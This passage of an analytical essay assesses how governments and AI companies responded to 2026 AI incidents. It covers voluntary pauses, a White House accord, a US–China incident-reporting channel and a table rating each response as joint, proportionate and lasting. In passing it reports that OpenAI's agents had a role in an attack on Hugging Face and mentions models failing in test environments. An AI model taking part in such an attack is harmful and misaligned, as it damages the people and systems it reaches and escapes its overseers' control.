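Several measures that look like responses to the incidents began before them. Illinois's AI law dates from 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models, but European lawmakers had set that date in 2024. New York's law on advanced AI takes effect in January 2027, but the state legislature first passed it in 2025.

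The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the AI industry. The investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack. Anthropic had published the framework behind its draft bill in June.

New controls on chip exports to China are among the proposals most likely to pass Congress, but the main reasons for them are rivalry with China and a scandal over Nvidia's dealings there. They could even make cooperation on safety harder.

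Without these measures, few government responses to the incidents remain. The main ones are the accord, the stalled Senate talks and the requests for incident reports, and even these had other causes, including the industry's warnings.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, after Trump and President Xi Jinping met, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' statements, which match closely except that China kept the word "AI". Both governments said the next exchange would happen by the end of November.

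On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced AI models before release and for keeping them under human control (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, amid new friction over American limits on chip sales, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump later told NBC that they had discussed AI and agreed that at least minimal safeguards would be good. When asked what these would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to a Romanian report, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. If their officials held a separate session of the dialogue, neither government appears to have announced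 any results. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

The channel resembles the duty to warn that governments accepted after Chernobyl. The two countries have to do almost nothing until something goes wrong, and they don't have to make their AI systems safer. Their governments agreed on the channel less than 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Chernobyl conventions took five months, but those were treaties open to every country.

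### Measuring the responses

A coordinated response, as defined earlier, has to be joint, proportionate to the risk and lasting. The table applies this standard to the main responses as of early December.

| Response | Joint? | Matched to the risk? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | No | It addressed faults in OpenAI's own systems | It ended after 11 days |
| Anthropic's training delay | No | Six weeks or more for one company | Runs until January, but outsiders cannot check it |
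| September endorsements | Four companies | No agreed pace or limit | Anthropic has begun working with evaluators |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Mostly repeats earlier promises | First deadline is 31 December |
| US–China channel | Two governments | Covers warnings, not prevention | No public record of its use |

None of these responses meets all three parts of the standard, but they can still be read as encouraging. OpenAI announced its first pause about five weeks after the attack, and the heads of the four biggest companies called for slower development within two months. After the first IPCC assessment, governments took two years to sign a climate convention, and it had no binding targets. Most governments imposed COVID-19 lockdowns only when people were already dying, whereas the AI companies slowed down before anything comparable had happened. They did so while Anthropic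 was preparing to sell shares and the president was playing down the danger.

However, speed alone is a poor measure of success. Governments reacted to COVID-19 almost as quickly and at far greater cost, with much of the world in lockdown about two months after WHO raised the alarm. But they failed to share supplies, and the AI companies have not yet tried anything as demanding. Each company paused voluntarily and could resume whenever it chose. None promised to stay paused until its rivals had made their systems safe too.

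I think the encouraging reading is right that the incidents made companies recognize the danger more openly. Executives found it easier to admit, and companies became more willing to make small sacrifices. But I agree with the sceptical reading about coordination, because no company has agreed to limit itself on the condition that its rivals do the same. That could change, since the talks are only months old.

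### Why the incidents were not an unmistakable alarm

Most people did not feel the effects of these incidents. The attack on Hugging Face did not close petrol stations or hospitals, and the companies could describe many of the failures as faults in test environments that they had since fixed. The incidents were clearly linked to AI but did not strongly affect daily life, and both were among the conditions for people to heed a warning.

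People also drew opposite conclusions from the incidents. The coalition that wrote to the Senate said the summer's events had made it clear that advanced AI posed catastrophic and possibly existential risks. That same month, the president was calling such claims a hoax. The disagreement continued in November, when Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Cryptographers were worried enough to set up an emergency review group, although the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power. The White House said that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

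These events were ambiguous, so governments' weak response to them is little evidence of how they would respond to a disaster that killed thousands of people and was clearly caused by AI. The companies' restraint also doesn't show that they would hold back much more after a clearer warning.

The leaders of the AI companies are a better test, because most of the ambiguity is gone for them. Since 12 September, each has known that the others take the danger seriously, and they have all said so in public. They can now discuss the risk with each other without embarrassment, which is what Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm would achieve. Yet eleven weeks later they were still asking Congress for limits they had not agreed on among themselves. Competition law and the short time explain part of this, but each company also still has reason to fear losing its lead if it slows down and the others don't.
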